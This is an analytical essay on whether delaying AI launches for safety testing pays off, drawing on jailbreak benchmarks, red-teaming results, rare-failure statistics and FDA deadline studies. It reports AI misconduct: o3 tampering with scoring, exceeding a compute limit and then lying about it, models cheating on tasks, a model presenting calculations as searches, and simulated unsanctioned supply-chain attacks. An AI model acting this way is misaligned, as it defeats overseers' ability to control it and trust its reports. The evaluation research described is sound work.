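- METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1 percent of all its attempts at tasks. In one exercise, which asked it to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.
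- Apollo Research gave o3 a computing budget of 100 credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and, when questioned, falsely reported that it had stayed within the original budget.
- OpenAI's own test of facts about people found that o3 gave invented answers 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor, o1. It also gave more correct answers, 59 percent against 47 percent, because it made more claims overall.

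All three are known failures with a severity of 1, because they were found in tests and OpenAI disclosed them on launch day. The short schedule may have left too little time to act on them. When OpenAI released o3, it wrote that it needed more research to understand why the model invented more facts.

On older dangers, o3 did at least as well as its predecessor, o1. Both models gave safe answers to 97 percent of the prompts in a public jailbreak test. When testers used adversarial requests to try to make the models identify people in photographs, o3 responded safely 95 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for o1. The GPT-4V system card had reported no such adversarial test, so OpenAI had evidently built one since then. Running an existing test on a new model takes little time, which supports Heidecke's claim about efficiency, but only for faults that already have tests.

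The Financial Times noted that OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become with specialised training, for example in biology, but had reported such results only for an older, less capable model. Automated testing had not closed this gap. For o3, OpenAI tested versions trained not to refuse requests, but it reported no biology results from a version given extra training to make it more dangerous. It used that method on gpt-oss a few months later.

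### GPT-5: heavily tested and jailbroken within a day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 without announcing a safety delay, but it tested the model extensively, so GPT-5 belongs in neither group. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, a spokesperson put the red teaming at about 5,000 hours. That equals nearly 30 people working full time for a month. OpenAI also gave outside groups early versions to test for deception, hacking skill and the ability to plan laboratory work.

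Within a day of the launch, at least three groups reported that they had jailbroken it. Two of them, NeuralTrust and Tenable, said they had needed only three and four messages. The third, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the model out of 100 percent, with higher scores being better:

| SPLX category | No safety instructions | Basic safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.4% | 43.4% |
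| Safety | 13.6% | 57.1% |
| Business alignment | 1.7% | 43% |

All three are security vendors, so a report of a broken model also advertises their services. This affects what they chose to test and publish, but it doesn't make the reports false, and others can check a jailbreak fairly easily. SPLX's lowest scores are for the model with no safety-related instructions, a setup that a software developer might use but that doesn't represent ChatGPT. Its "business alignment" category doesn't obviously concern safety. Converting the scores into an attack success rate would require knowing how SPLX weighted its scenarios.

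OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 on the same public jailbreak test, where o3 had resisted 97 percent of attempts. That test uses a fixed set of known attacks, whereas NeuralTrust and Tenable worked towards their goal over several messages and could adjust each one to the model's last reply. The failure probably counts as missed, because OpenAI had tested for jailbreaks and reported reassuring results. Its severity is probably 1, because SC Media did not report that anyone had used the answers to hurt people.

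The speed of the GPT-5 jailbreaks is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's 5,000 hours of red-teaming were too few. If 10,000 people each spent half an hour trying to break the model on its first day, they would match that total.

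## How to compare delayed and quick launches, and what the comparison shows

GPT-4 came out after six months of safety work, and a student jailbroke it within days. The text version of GPT-4o had only one week of tests for its most serious risks, and researchers jailbroke it in the month it was released. The two launches did equally badly if the only measure is whether anyone got past the safeguards.

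### Why "was it jailbroken?" is the wrong question

Checking whether a product can be jailbroken doesn't help compare delayed launches with quick ones, because almost any product can be. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Somebody nearly always jailbreaks a product after launch because so many people try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and people make n independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the public makes 100,000 attempts in the first week. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average, the chance of at least one jailbreak is 99.995 percent. If one in ten succeeds, a jailbreak is practically certain. The second product is a thousand times easier to break than the first, but both count as jailbroken.

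### Four better measures

An attack success rate is more informative, as long as the same testers run the same attacks on both products. Developers' own figures rarely meet this condition. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR AI, points out that companies have usually compared a new model with their own previous one, which doesn't show how it compares with a competitor's.

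FAR AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models in July 2026 and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. The estimated cost was $58 across all fields for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

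*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was delayed and that the US government had also asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5. The test is not good evidence that such delays improve safeguards, because FAR AI credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, and the GPT-5.6 delay lasted 13 days. There is also no documented evidence that Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had little testing, so the test compares well-defended models with badly defended ones rather than delayed launches with quick ones.

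METR also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A delay spent looking for jailbreaks may not reduce cheating, so a fair comparison needs tests for both the fault the delay was meant to fix and a different fault.

Even when a comparison covers only jailbreaks, the choice of attack can determine which product looks safer. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) put the same 200 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in ten languages. In Turkish, one attack got unsafe answers 54 percent of the time from GPT-4o and 16 percent of the time from Sonnet 4. With another attack, the rates were 5 percent for GPT-4o and 44 percent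 for Sonnet 4.

A shared test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that scores how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering innocent ones. Gray Swan keeps the questions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train on them. In the tracker's test of chemical-weapons safeguards, a single attack attempt had a 1.4 percent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

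Attacker effort is another useful measure because it distinguishes between products even when all of them can be broken. AISI records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies of AISI calls this a "pretty rough metric" (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*), since it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. FAR AI's dollar figures have a similar limit because they assume an unskilled attacker using its tools, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

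Severity matters because some jailbreaks can be far more useful to an attacker than others. The four-step scale used in earlier sections measures the harm that followed a failure, so every jailbreak that hurt nobody scores 1, whether it produced a rude joke or a working cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a finer scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the scale rates how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The scale is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

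Launches with a weaker testing record can look better when compared by time to repair. Microsoft capped the length of Bing chats ten days after launch, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within five days. Three months after GPT-4's launch, the most popular role-play jailbreak still worked on between 28 and 56 percent of requests, depending on the study. But Microsoft only had to limit the chats and OpenAI could restore an older version, and neither remedy would have stopped jailbreaks of GPT-4. OpenAI cannot repair downloaded copies of gpt-oss at all. Repair times are therefore only worth comparing for faults of the same kind.

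### Bing Chat and GPT-4

The fairest way to use these measures is on matched pairs, two products as alike as possible except in how much testing they had. Bing Chat and GPT-4 look like a good match because Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. It came out five weeks before GPT-4's official release, so its developers had less time to finish the model.

Bing's worst documented failure in its first weeks rates a 2 for severity because it upset a journalist enough to disturb his sleep. GPT-4's early failures were jailbreaks that hurt nobody, so they rate a 1. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft not to use the model in Bing without further training, and the outcome fits that advice.

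Microsoft and OpenAI had tested the model behind Bing for about five months, only a little less than OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. Bing seems to have lacked training and a test of long conversations. It was also a different product, with its own standing instructions and a search engine attached, and either could have contributed to its behaviour. Running the same 20-question conversations on both chatbots in March 2023 would have helped to separate these causes, but no such test is available. Comparing the two chatbots therefore gives some evidence for finishing a model before release, and weaker evidence for testing it longer.

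### GPT-4o in text and in voice

GPT-4o is the only model for which OpenAI launched one version quickly and delayed another. The text version came out in May 2024 after a one-week test of catastrophic risks, and OpenAI held back Advanced Voice Mode until the end of July. Comparing the two launches controls for the developer and largely for the model's capability.

In one comparison, OpenAI ran the same safety tests on the quickly launched text version and the released voice version, which had been delayed. A speech program read the tests aloud to the voice version. It gave safe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the text version. The delayed version did slightly worse on this measure, although the speech program could account for the two-percentage-point difference.

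Voice mode has nearly all the weaknesses of a text chatbot and several of its own, such as imitating the user. Coming within two points of text counts as a success for the delay if voice mode would have been much less safe without the extra work, but the delay achieved little if it would have been about as safe anyway. Testing the June version, which OpenAI judged unready, alongside the July one would show which is true, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

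The record of actual harm points the other way. The most serious allegations, in the lawsuits over suicides, concern ChatGPT's text conversations. But far more people have typed to GPT-4o than have talked to it, and OpenAI changed the model several times before the deaths. The randomised trial of 981 ChatGPT users accounts for the difference in use, and it found slightly less emotional dependence among people who used voice than among those who typed for the same length of time. The trial compares text and voice fairly, but it took place after the launch and can't show whether a month's delay made voice safer.

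### Sora and Sora 2

OpenAI has never said how long it tested Sora 2, so comparing it with the first Sora isn't really comparing a delayed launch with a quick one. People would probably still find this pair the most convincing, because Sora 2 caused much more documented trouble.

OpenAI's filter results don't show whether its filters got better or worse between the first Sora and Sora 2, because the test sets were different. The filters on the first Sora caught 97.6 percent of nudity and suggestive content, while those on Sora 2 caught between 95.1 and 99.7 percent of unsafe videos, depending on the category.

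NewsGuard asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims and got 16, but it didn't try the same requests on the first Sora, so its test can't be used to compare the two launches. If the first Sora had also produced 16, the difference between the launches would lie in how realistic the videos were and how many people saw them. If it had produced four, the more likely explanation would be that the first Sora had better safeguards. Outsiders can no longer run the test because OpenAI has closed Sora.

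The pair does support restricting access, as the first Sora did by limiting who could use it and who could upload pictures of people.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 have been through several shared tests, so this pair has the best data. ChatGPT originally ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022. GPT-3.5 is not a documented quick launch, and it is unclear how long safety work delayed GPT-4. But OpenAI described an unusually long safety effort for GPT-4 and said it had worked, and independent tests can check whether it did.

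| Test | Model versions | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail: unsafe answers, plain requests in English | June 2023 | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| MultiJail: unsafe answers, role-play jailbreak in English | June 2023 | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| MultiJail: same jailbreak, with whichever language worked | June 2023 | 99.37% | 79.05% |
| Transferable attacks: plain requests | March 2023 | 1.8% | 8.0% |
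| Transferable attacks: at least one attack worked | March 2023 | 86.6% | 46.9% |
| DecodingTrust: toxic text at least once in 25 tries, ordinary instructions | March 2023 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| DecodingTrust: the same, hostile instructions | March 2023 | 99% | 100% |

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. The researchers sent the requests with and without the most popular role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat. In English without that prompt, ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers and GPT-4 gave three, which is no real difference. With the prompt, ChatGPT gave about 227 and GPT-4 about 89. That gap of 44 percentage points is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error for a test of this size is about seven points.

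The gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT narrows if an attacker tries several languages. GPT-4's unsafe rate was about two fifths of ChatGPT's in English, but four fifths when the researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the languages. GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own. In a pilot, its grades agreed closely with human raters' grades, but the pilot used only ChatGPT's answers.

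A bigger problem with using this result to defend the delay is that the researchers tested the June version of GPT-4, not the March launch version. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* tested the same jailbreak on both versions and found that its success rate fell from 78 percent in March to 31 percent in June. The June figure is close to MultiJail's 28 percent, so the launch version might well have done no better than ChatGPT's 72 percent. GPT-3.5 barely changed over the same months in Shen and colleagues' tests. Most of GPT-4's lead on this jailbreak therefore probably came from repairs after the launch, though the studies used different questions.

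The other two studies tested the March versions, which makes them better evidence about the launch. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used a program to develop attacks on freely available models, mainly one called Vicuna, and then tried them on commercial models that the researchers couldn't inspect. With 388 harmful requests, at least one attack worked 86.6 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4, 47.9 percent on Anthropic's Claude 1 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures for the OpenAI models, 87.9 and 53.6 percent.)

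The researchers warned that this ranking might mislead. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, so an attack that worked on Vicuna was likely to work on GPT-3.5 too, but less likely to work on GPT-4 or Claude. The detailed results also make GPT-4 look less robust than the totals do. Attacks developed on Vicuna models alone worked on 34.3 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5 percent of those to GPT-4. A longer attack that joined several together worked on 79.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and only 24.2 percent of those to GPT-4. GPT-4's lower rate was partly due to confusion rather than a safeguard, because it often failed to understand the input and asked what it meant.

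GPT-4 also answered about 31 of the 388 plain requests, while GPT-3.5 answered seven. OpenAI had reported an 82 percent fall in responses to requests for disallowed content. Both results can be right, because OpenAI used its own, deliberately difficult prompts. But an outsider who ran only the test with plain requests would have concluded that the safety work had made those requests more likely to succeed.

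Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue pieces of text and used an automated scorer to check for toxic language such as insults. With ordinary instructions and harmless text, both models rarely produced any. With hostile instructions, nearly every prompt produced something toxic within 25 tries. That measure has the same flaw as asking whether a product was ever jailbroken, so the researchers also averaged the worst score for each prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.76 and GPT-4 averaged 0.91, so GPT-4 was easier to mislead. The researchers suggest that it followed the misleading instructions more precisely.

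GPT-4 usually did better than ChatGPT on standard tests, including some older adversarial ones written by people. Overall, the evidence suggests that by June 2023 GPT-4 resisted a well-known jailbreak much better than ChatGPT. At launch, it resisted some attacks better and others worse.

### Other explanations for the differences

Even if delayed products had clearly done better in all four pairs, something other than the delay could have caused the difference. Other factors could also hide a benefit of delaying in some cases.

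GPT-4 might be safer than ChatGPT regardless of testing, because a more capable model might understand better when a request is harmful, but there isn't much evidence for this. AISI analyzed data from a public competition in attacking models and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). DecodingTrust suggests that greater capability can even make a model less safe.

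Safety training, on the other hand, can make a large difference without any change in capability. In the MultiJail study, extra safety training in several languages lowered ChatGPT's average unsafe rate under the jailbreak in languages other than English from about 81 to 60 percent. That closed about half the gap with GPT-4, whose rate was 41 percent. The training also made ChatGPT somewhat less useful. This is probably the best evidence in any of the pairs that safety work itself helps, but it comes from an experiment on one model, not from comparing two launches.

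**Riskier products get the delays.** Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so those patients may die more often even if the drugs work. Similarly, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its unusual hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulations before the release, Astra attacked outside software more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A simple comparison would suggest that the delay made Astra worse. gpt-oss would raise the same difficulty, since OpenAI delayed it because people could download it, and the summary of Davies's talk describes downloadable models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

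Comparing a product with an earlier version of itself avoids this problem. During the work on GPT-4o's voice, for instance, correct refusals to identify a speaker rose from 83 to 98 percent. Such a comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the safety work from the effects of other changes made in between.

Sora 2 users made almost seven million videos a day, so the app could have produced more harmful videos than the first Sora even with much better safeguards. Laboratory tests avoid this difference in use because researchers send each product the same number of requests. Popularity still affects these tests somewhat, because researchers often collect attacks from members of the public, who mostly write them for the products they use.

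**Press scrutiny.** Bing's most famous failure reached the public because a newspaper columnist spent two hours provoking the chatbot and published the result. An announced safety delay could draw more scrutiny, because a failure after months of testing makes a better story, but a report that a company hurried could also do so. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and all the products in these pairs were famous enough to attract plenty of press attention.

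**Safeguards improve over time.** A product released later benefits from what its developer learned in the meantime, including from other products. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, by asking them for help with biological misuse. Its experts got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a jailbreak they developed themselves to get past the newer system's.

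That is roughly a fortyfold increase. If all new products improved at the same rate, the effort needed to break one would double about every five weeks, and a month's delay would make a product look much safer even if nobody tested it during that month.

The rate does not apply everywhere. Two systems are weak evidence for a trend, and release date is far from the only factor. One model that Davies described took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards, and expects attackers to keep improving too. FAR AI's results from July 2026 also vary widely, with over a hundredfold difference in cost between models on sale at the same time.

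Improvement over time should matter least for Bing and GPT-4, which came out five weeks apart, and for the two versions of GPT-4o, which came out 11 weeks apart. It may explain some of GPT-4's advantage over ChatGPT. It can't explain the results for Sora, because the later product caused more trouble. For that product to cause less trouble, better safeguards would have had to outweigh its greater realism and much wider use.

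### How much four pairs can prove

If delay made no difference and each pair were equally likely to favour either product, the chance that all four would favour the delayed product would be (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. That is about 6 percent, just above the 5 percent that researchers often use as the cutoff for a convincing result.

The four real pairs are not all independent, because GPT-4 appears in two of them. If it was simply a well-made product, both pairs would favour it for that reason. Counting those two as one result leaves three independent results, and the chance rises to 1 in 8. OpenAI also developed the models behind all four pairs, so even a clear pattern might be due more to OpenAI than to the delays.

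The four pairs do not all favour delay. The results for GPT-4o are mixed, and the tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 conflict. A generous scorer might count three pairs in favour of the delayed product. But if delay made no difference, at least three of four independent pairs would still favour it about 31 percent of the time. People also tend to remember these launches because of how they turned out, which makes the calculation even less reliable.

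More pairs would help, but if delay improved the outcome in 70 percent of pairs, a study would need nearly 40 independent pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance threshold. OpenAI has linked seven launches to safety work in more than three years. Running a few shared tests on a product before and after its delay would show more than waiting decades for enough launches.

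| Pair | What it supports | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat and GPT-4 | Finishing a model's training before release prevents some disturbing behaviour | Weak: both had months of testing, and the products differed in other ways |
| GPT-4o in text and in voice | The delayed voice version was about as safe as text on the one shared test | Very weak for or against delay: voice has extra risks, and the versions had different exposure |
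| Sora and Sora 2 | Limits on access and on uploading pictures of people reduce harm | Moderate for the limits; very weak for testing time, which is unknown for Sora 2 |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | GPT-4 resisted a popular jailbreak much better by June 2023, but followed some hostile instructions more readily at launch | Strong for a difference between the models; weak for delay, because much of the June advantage probably came from later repairs |

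## What an extra month of testing is worth

Comparing whole launches can show, at best, the average value of testing. A developer that has tested for six months and is considering another delay needs to know the marginal value, which is the harm a seventh month would prevent minus the losses from waiting. This can be close to zero even if the first six months prevented a lot of harm.

Suppose a product starts with 100 serious faults and each month of testing removes half of those left. Six months would remove about 98, or 16 a month on average. The seventh month would remove less than one. Real testing is less regular, and a new kind of test can uncover many new faults, but testers generally find the common faults first.

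### How rarity limits testing

The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts also applies to faults that appear without anyone trying to cause them. If such a fault appears with probability p in each conversation, testers have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations.

| How often the fault appears | Test conversations | Chance of seeing it | Occurrences per day in 10 million conversations |
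|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 10,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.995% | 10,000 |
| Once in a million | 100,000 | 9.5% | 10 |
| Once in a million | 200,000 | 18% | 10 |

Doubling the test barely improves the chance of finding the common fault, because 5,000 conversations are nearly always enough to expose it. It raises the chance of finding the rare fault by less than nine percentage points. The developer would still have a four-in-five chance of missing the rare fault and releasing a product that goes wrong ten times a day. Testers would need about 3 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the rare fault, and the public would have that many in seven hours.

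If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, and testers have already held n conversations, the next one has a p(1 − p)ⁿ chance of being the first to show the fault. That chance is highest when p is about 1/n, so extra testing is best at finding faults that occur about once in n conversations. If testers hold 100,000 conversations a month, a seventh month changes that rate from one in 600,000 to one in 700,000. Reaching faults ten times rarer than the first six months could reach would take another four and a half years.

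Testers can save most of that time by choosing the right conversations, though they have to guess which ones to try. If a fault appears once in a million conversations overall, but only in an unusual kind that makes up a thousandth of all use, it appears once in a thousand conversations of that kind. Testing five thousand of those would expose it 99 percent of the time. Bing's trouble in chats of 15 or more questions was probably a fault like this.

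The arithmetic also holds only if testers recognise the fault when they see it. If they miss half of its occurrences, 100,000 conversations are only as useful as 50,000 in which they miss none.

### What a clean test can rule out

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret tests that find nothing. If a fault does not appear in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A fault with rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing in n trials. That is roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which equals 5 percent when pn is about 3.

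When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo about 54,000 past coding tasks, its monitor flagged no action that formed part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, such actions could still occur in up to one task in 18,000. If customers gave Astra a million similar tasks a day, the number of such actions may well be zero, but a test of this size can't rule out as many as 56 a day.

Another 54,000 clean tasks would lower the ceiling only to one in 36,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million clean tasks. Even then, the ceiling would apply only to tasks like those in the test, which OpenAI's own employees had set. A customer with looser controls or more unusual requests might see a different rate.

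### Why attacks don't follow this arithmetic

Attackers search for faults deliberately, dropping what fails, adjusting what nearly works and sharing what succeeds. A jailbreak that nobody would stumble on in a million ordinary conversations can work most of the time for everyone who copies it, so it has no fixed failure rate that a developer could measure before launch.

The public can also match a developer's effort very quickly. OpenAI spent 5,000 hours red teaming GPT-5, and 100,000 people could match that in three minutes each. If OpenAI had doubled its red teaming, they would have needed only six minutes each.

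An hour of expert testing is worth more than an hour of casual probing by the public, because experts know which weaknesses to look for and can often test the model with its outer filters switched off. But only one member of the public needs to succeed. A developer therefore gains little from spending an extra month collecting more examples of jailbreaks, since attackers can change the wording. It gains more from building a safeguard that makes a whole class of attack slow or expensive.

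### Evidence that testers need time

In the Financial Times' 2025 report on OpenAI's shrinking test schedules, a source said that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeated the account. Some of o3's testers had only days. If they had also needed two months to find something comparable, they would have found it after the launch.

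This is the recollection of one anonymous person, who was unhappy with OpenAI and said, "They are just not prioritising public safety at all." The account doesn't specify the capabilities or explain why they took two months to appear. The testers may have needed that long to learn how to use the model, or OpenAI may have given them a better version partway through. Automation has probably shortened some of this work since 2022. The testimony is a good reason to prefer two months of testing to one week, but it isn't evidence about whether a seventh month would help.

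Some discoveries take longer than any plausible delay. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the interviewer observed that people were still finding prompts that brought out unknown abilities months after a model's release. The tester's answer was to stop relying on prompts alone. Testers can train the model further to see what it can do, or they can identify where it gets stuck and ask whether the model would be dangerous if somebody fixed those problems. Both methods try to anticipate what users would eventually discover.

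### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried to estimate the rate of rare failures from small tests. Testers normally ask a model each question once and record whether the answer was harmful. The researchers instead measured each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that it would produce a harmful answer, even if it usually produced a refusal. Two questions that both get refusals may have elicitation probabilities as different as one in a hundred and one in a billion.

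The highest elicitation probability rises as the number of questions grows, because a bigger batch is more likely to include an unusually effective question. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of questions increases tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink toward zero by roughly the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again each time the number of questions grows tenfold, to −2.7 and then −1.8, the riskiest of 100,000 questions will have a chance of nearly 2 percent. A developer that tested only 1,000 questions might not have seen any failures, but somebody who asked the riskiest of the 100,000 questions 50 times would probably get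 a harmful answer.

The researchers tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were. For a developer deciding whether to launch, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that modelled all the questions instead of the riskiest few.

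A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but an ordinary test that finds no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate. Jones and colleagues also found that even when no single question was likely to cause a failure, the chance that at least one of several hundred thousand would cause one could be high.

Their forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend a fixed budget. In one experiment, the researchers chose between many attack questions from a cheap model and fewer from a more expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the options differed in risk by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

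No one has yet tested the method at the scale of a real launch. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the original test, while popular chatbots answer billions. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less work than sampling many answers and judging each one. They also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of questions after launch. Attackers adapt to the model they are targeting, so the forecasts suit accidental failures and unsophisticated misuse better than determined attacks.

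### Checking a forecast against real use

OpenAI is one of the few developers to have publicly compared its forecasts with what happened after launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which the company later used on Astra's coding tasks. Before launch, the new model rewrites the last answer in old conversations, and automated graders look for failures. After launch, the same graders count the failures in real conversations.

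The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of failure, including sexual content and lying about tool use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked at 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in seven, about what guessing would achieve.

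A much simpler forecast, that each failure would be exactly as common as in the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but no more accurate overall. It was more accurate for only three of the nine kinds whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and for eight of the 11 whose rates changed by at least that much. The second result is encouraging, though two equally good methods would produce a result at least that lopsided in the simulation's favour about 11 percent of the time.

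The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. At 10 million answers a day, that would mean 3,520 cases a day instead of the predicted 170. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product, and estimated that reproducing the product's setting perfectly would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

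The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real figures, which guards against adjusting the forecasts to fit. But they had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, so OpenAI could not have used exactly these forecasts when deciding whether to launch.

Simulation has two advantages over testing for longer. First, the new model seldom classifies simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1 percent of them, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all conventional tests. Second, a developer can simulate more conversations by adding computing power. In principle, this could produce a month's worth of ordinary conversations in a few days, which would make it hard to justify delaying a launch by a month to get more of them.

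OpenAI says the method can't measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked.

Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent group could therefore make a rougher check of a developer's forecasts without seeing its private data, at least for ordinary chat.

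### Deadlines and drug safety

There have been too few AI launches to show whether rushed decisions cause more harm, but regulators have approved hundreds of medicines under deadlines. In 1992, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies. In return, the agency agreed to rule on most applications within 12 months (later ten) and on urgent ones within six. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that approvals then began to cluster in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely as others to be withdrawn later.

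The FDA disputed the figures and said it could not reproduce them, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the same article, an FDA official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's group had put only a minority in that category, so the two sides seem to have disagreed even about which drugs to compare.

Carpenter then published a correction, admitting that the study had left out four or five of the FDA's most severe safety warnings, but said the agency's own records were also missing many. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline later received a severe warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Before the correction, the figures were 14 and 3 percent.

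The correction reduced the ratio from nearly 5 to 3. Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6. Moving a few drugs between groups would change the result a lot.

The argument continued after a larger follow-up. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the later record of 337 drugs, accounting for each drug's novelty and the disease it treated. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a severe new warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, said the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Neither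 side was neutral, as Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the first study.

The best support for Carpenter's idea comes from research on a different sort of deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in those surges had more harmful effects afterwards, including hospitalisations and deaths. Rushed decisions seem a more likely cause than coincidence, because it is hard to see why riskier drugs would happen to reach the end of their reviews in December in many countries.

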